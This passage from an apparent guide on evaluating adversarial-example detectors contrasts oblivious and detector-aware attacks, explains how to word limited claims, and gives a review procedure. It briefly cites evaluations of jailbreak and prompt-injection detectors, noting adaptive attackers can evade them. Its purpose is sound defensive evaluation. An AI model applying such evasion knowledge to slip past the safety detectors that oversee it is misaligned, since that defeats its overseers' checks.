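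*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) argues that an attacker may often be unaware of the detector. Many companies build on public models, which attackers can download and study. A company can quietly add a filter without changing the model, so an attacker might know everything about the classifier and nothing about the filter. The paper treats an attacker who knows about both as an extreme case, but it tests that case too.

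*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues against ignoring protections that a knowledgeable attacker could bypass, as researchers usually do. Login systems, for example, limit failed attempts because this makes guessing much harder. The paper tests detectors that remember the last 50 queries. If a PGD attack failed on its first step, these detectors usually caught the next query.

This kind of detector works only if the attacker sends every step of the attack to the protected system. An attacker with a private copy of the classifier can send just the final image. OARS also showed that attackers without a copy can adjust their queries to avoid detection.

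*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* makes the critics' case. It calls tests without detector-aware attacks "of very limited utility" and finds no justification for studying attackers who don't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against them, and they later regretted not saying so clearly.

The critics rely on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A defence may rely on a secret if the owner can easily replace the secret and an attacker can't work it out by sending queries. Blacklight's secret random number is easy to replace. Keeping a filter secret is harder to justify, because rejected images reveal that something is checking them, and the owner would need a new detector once attackers worked out how the filter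 operates. Publishing the detector's design also makes the filter harder to keep secret.

However, the same document states that anyone claiming to break a defence must stay within the conditions its designers set. If a paper claims only to detect PGD examples made without regard to the detector, a detector-aware attack shows that the claim has little value wherever attackers can adapt, but it doesn't prove the claim false.

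#### When an oblivious test is enough

An oblivious test can be enough when the attacker has no chance to respond, such as when a company searches its stored images for past attacks or a researcher removes known adversarial examples from a dataset. Those images already exist, so the attacker can't change them to evade the detector. The test still has to use attacks like the ones in the collection.

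A detector can also be useful against people who copy attacks from public tools without modifying them. That benefit may not last, so the operator should keep testing the detector against new attacks. For a public service where attackers can try again after a rejection, only a detector-aware test is informative.

Oblivious tests are also an easy way to find bad detectors. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses them this way on jailbreak detectors. It tests published prompts, excludes attackers who adapt to the detector, and looks for problems that arise even without such attackers. It reports results at false positive rates of 5% and 1%. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly treats non-adaptive attacks as a valuable baseline that often understates what a resourceful attacker can do.

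#### How to word a limited claim

A limited claim should name the attacks and give the threshold's measured false positive rate. It should also state that the attacks ignored the detector. With invented figures, an abstract could read:

> On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 92% of successful PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples at a measured false positive rate of 5.2%. We did not test attacks designed to evade the detector, and we make no claim about them.

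The full paper would add the perturbation sizes and the joint success rate. Words such as "robust", "secure" and "white-box" suggest protection against attackers who adapt, so they don't belong in a claim like this. The limits should appear in the abstract, because many readers won't read the threat model section.

### A procedure for reviewers and buyers

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by finding an error in one line, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a serious flaw in an evaluation doesn't have to build a successful attack to reject it. The detector may still work, but the evaluation is no longer evidence that it does. Zhang and colleagues also argue that new defences need strong evidence, because so many earlier ones failed.

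Tramèr and colleagues make a similar distinction about their re-tests. Their main aim was to check whether the original evaluations were appropriate, and they don't claim that the underlying techniques have no merit.

A reviewer or buyer can work through these steps:

1. **State the claim.** Write down the dataset, attacks, budget, attacker's knowledge and false positive rate. If the paper doesn't give them and its designers can't supply them, stop and call the result inconclusive.
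2. **Check the false alarms.** A buyer should run the detector on clean inputs from the intended service. A reviewer can check that the false positive rate comes from images that the designers used for nothing else. If the rate is too high for the intended use, reject the detector.
3. **Look for attacks that work.** If an attack within the claimed conditions succeeds more often than the claim allows, reject the claim. A buyer should reject the detector if the joint success rate is too high for the intended use. Further tests can't lower it.
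4. **Look for detector-aware attacks.** If attackers could adapt and nobody has tested this, the result is inconclusive for that use. The detector may still be suitable for sorting stored images.
5. **Check any attack that failed.** It should pass both planted-example tests at a setting where random search rarely succeeds, stop improving when the tester doubles the number of steps, and reach 100% success at a large enough budget. If it doesn't, call the result inconclusive until someone repairs the attack or explains the problem.
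6. **Compare the claim with robust classifiers.** If it implies a better classifier than any known, wait for an independent re-test.
7. **Accept the result only for the configuration tested.** Repeat the relevant steps after any change to the classifier, data or threshold.

A buyer worried about targeted attacks who follows the procedure would reject the detector in *Learning to Verify* at step 3, because more than half of such attacks succeed on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget. A reviewer could still accept the paper's comparison with the four baselines after asking for the missing figures.

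Some results should still be reported as inconclusive after a re-test. The two evaluations of AmI at β = 60 still disagree, and more runs of the same kind won't help until someone finds out why the code gives different results.

If a paper's evaluation is inconclusive, a reviewer can send it back and ask for one particular test. A buyer who has to decide immediately should plan as if the detector provided no protection against attackers who adapt to it. The detector may still be worth installing to catch simple attacks, if the false alarms are tolerable and the other safeguards remain in place.
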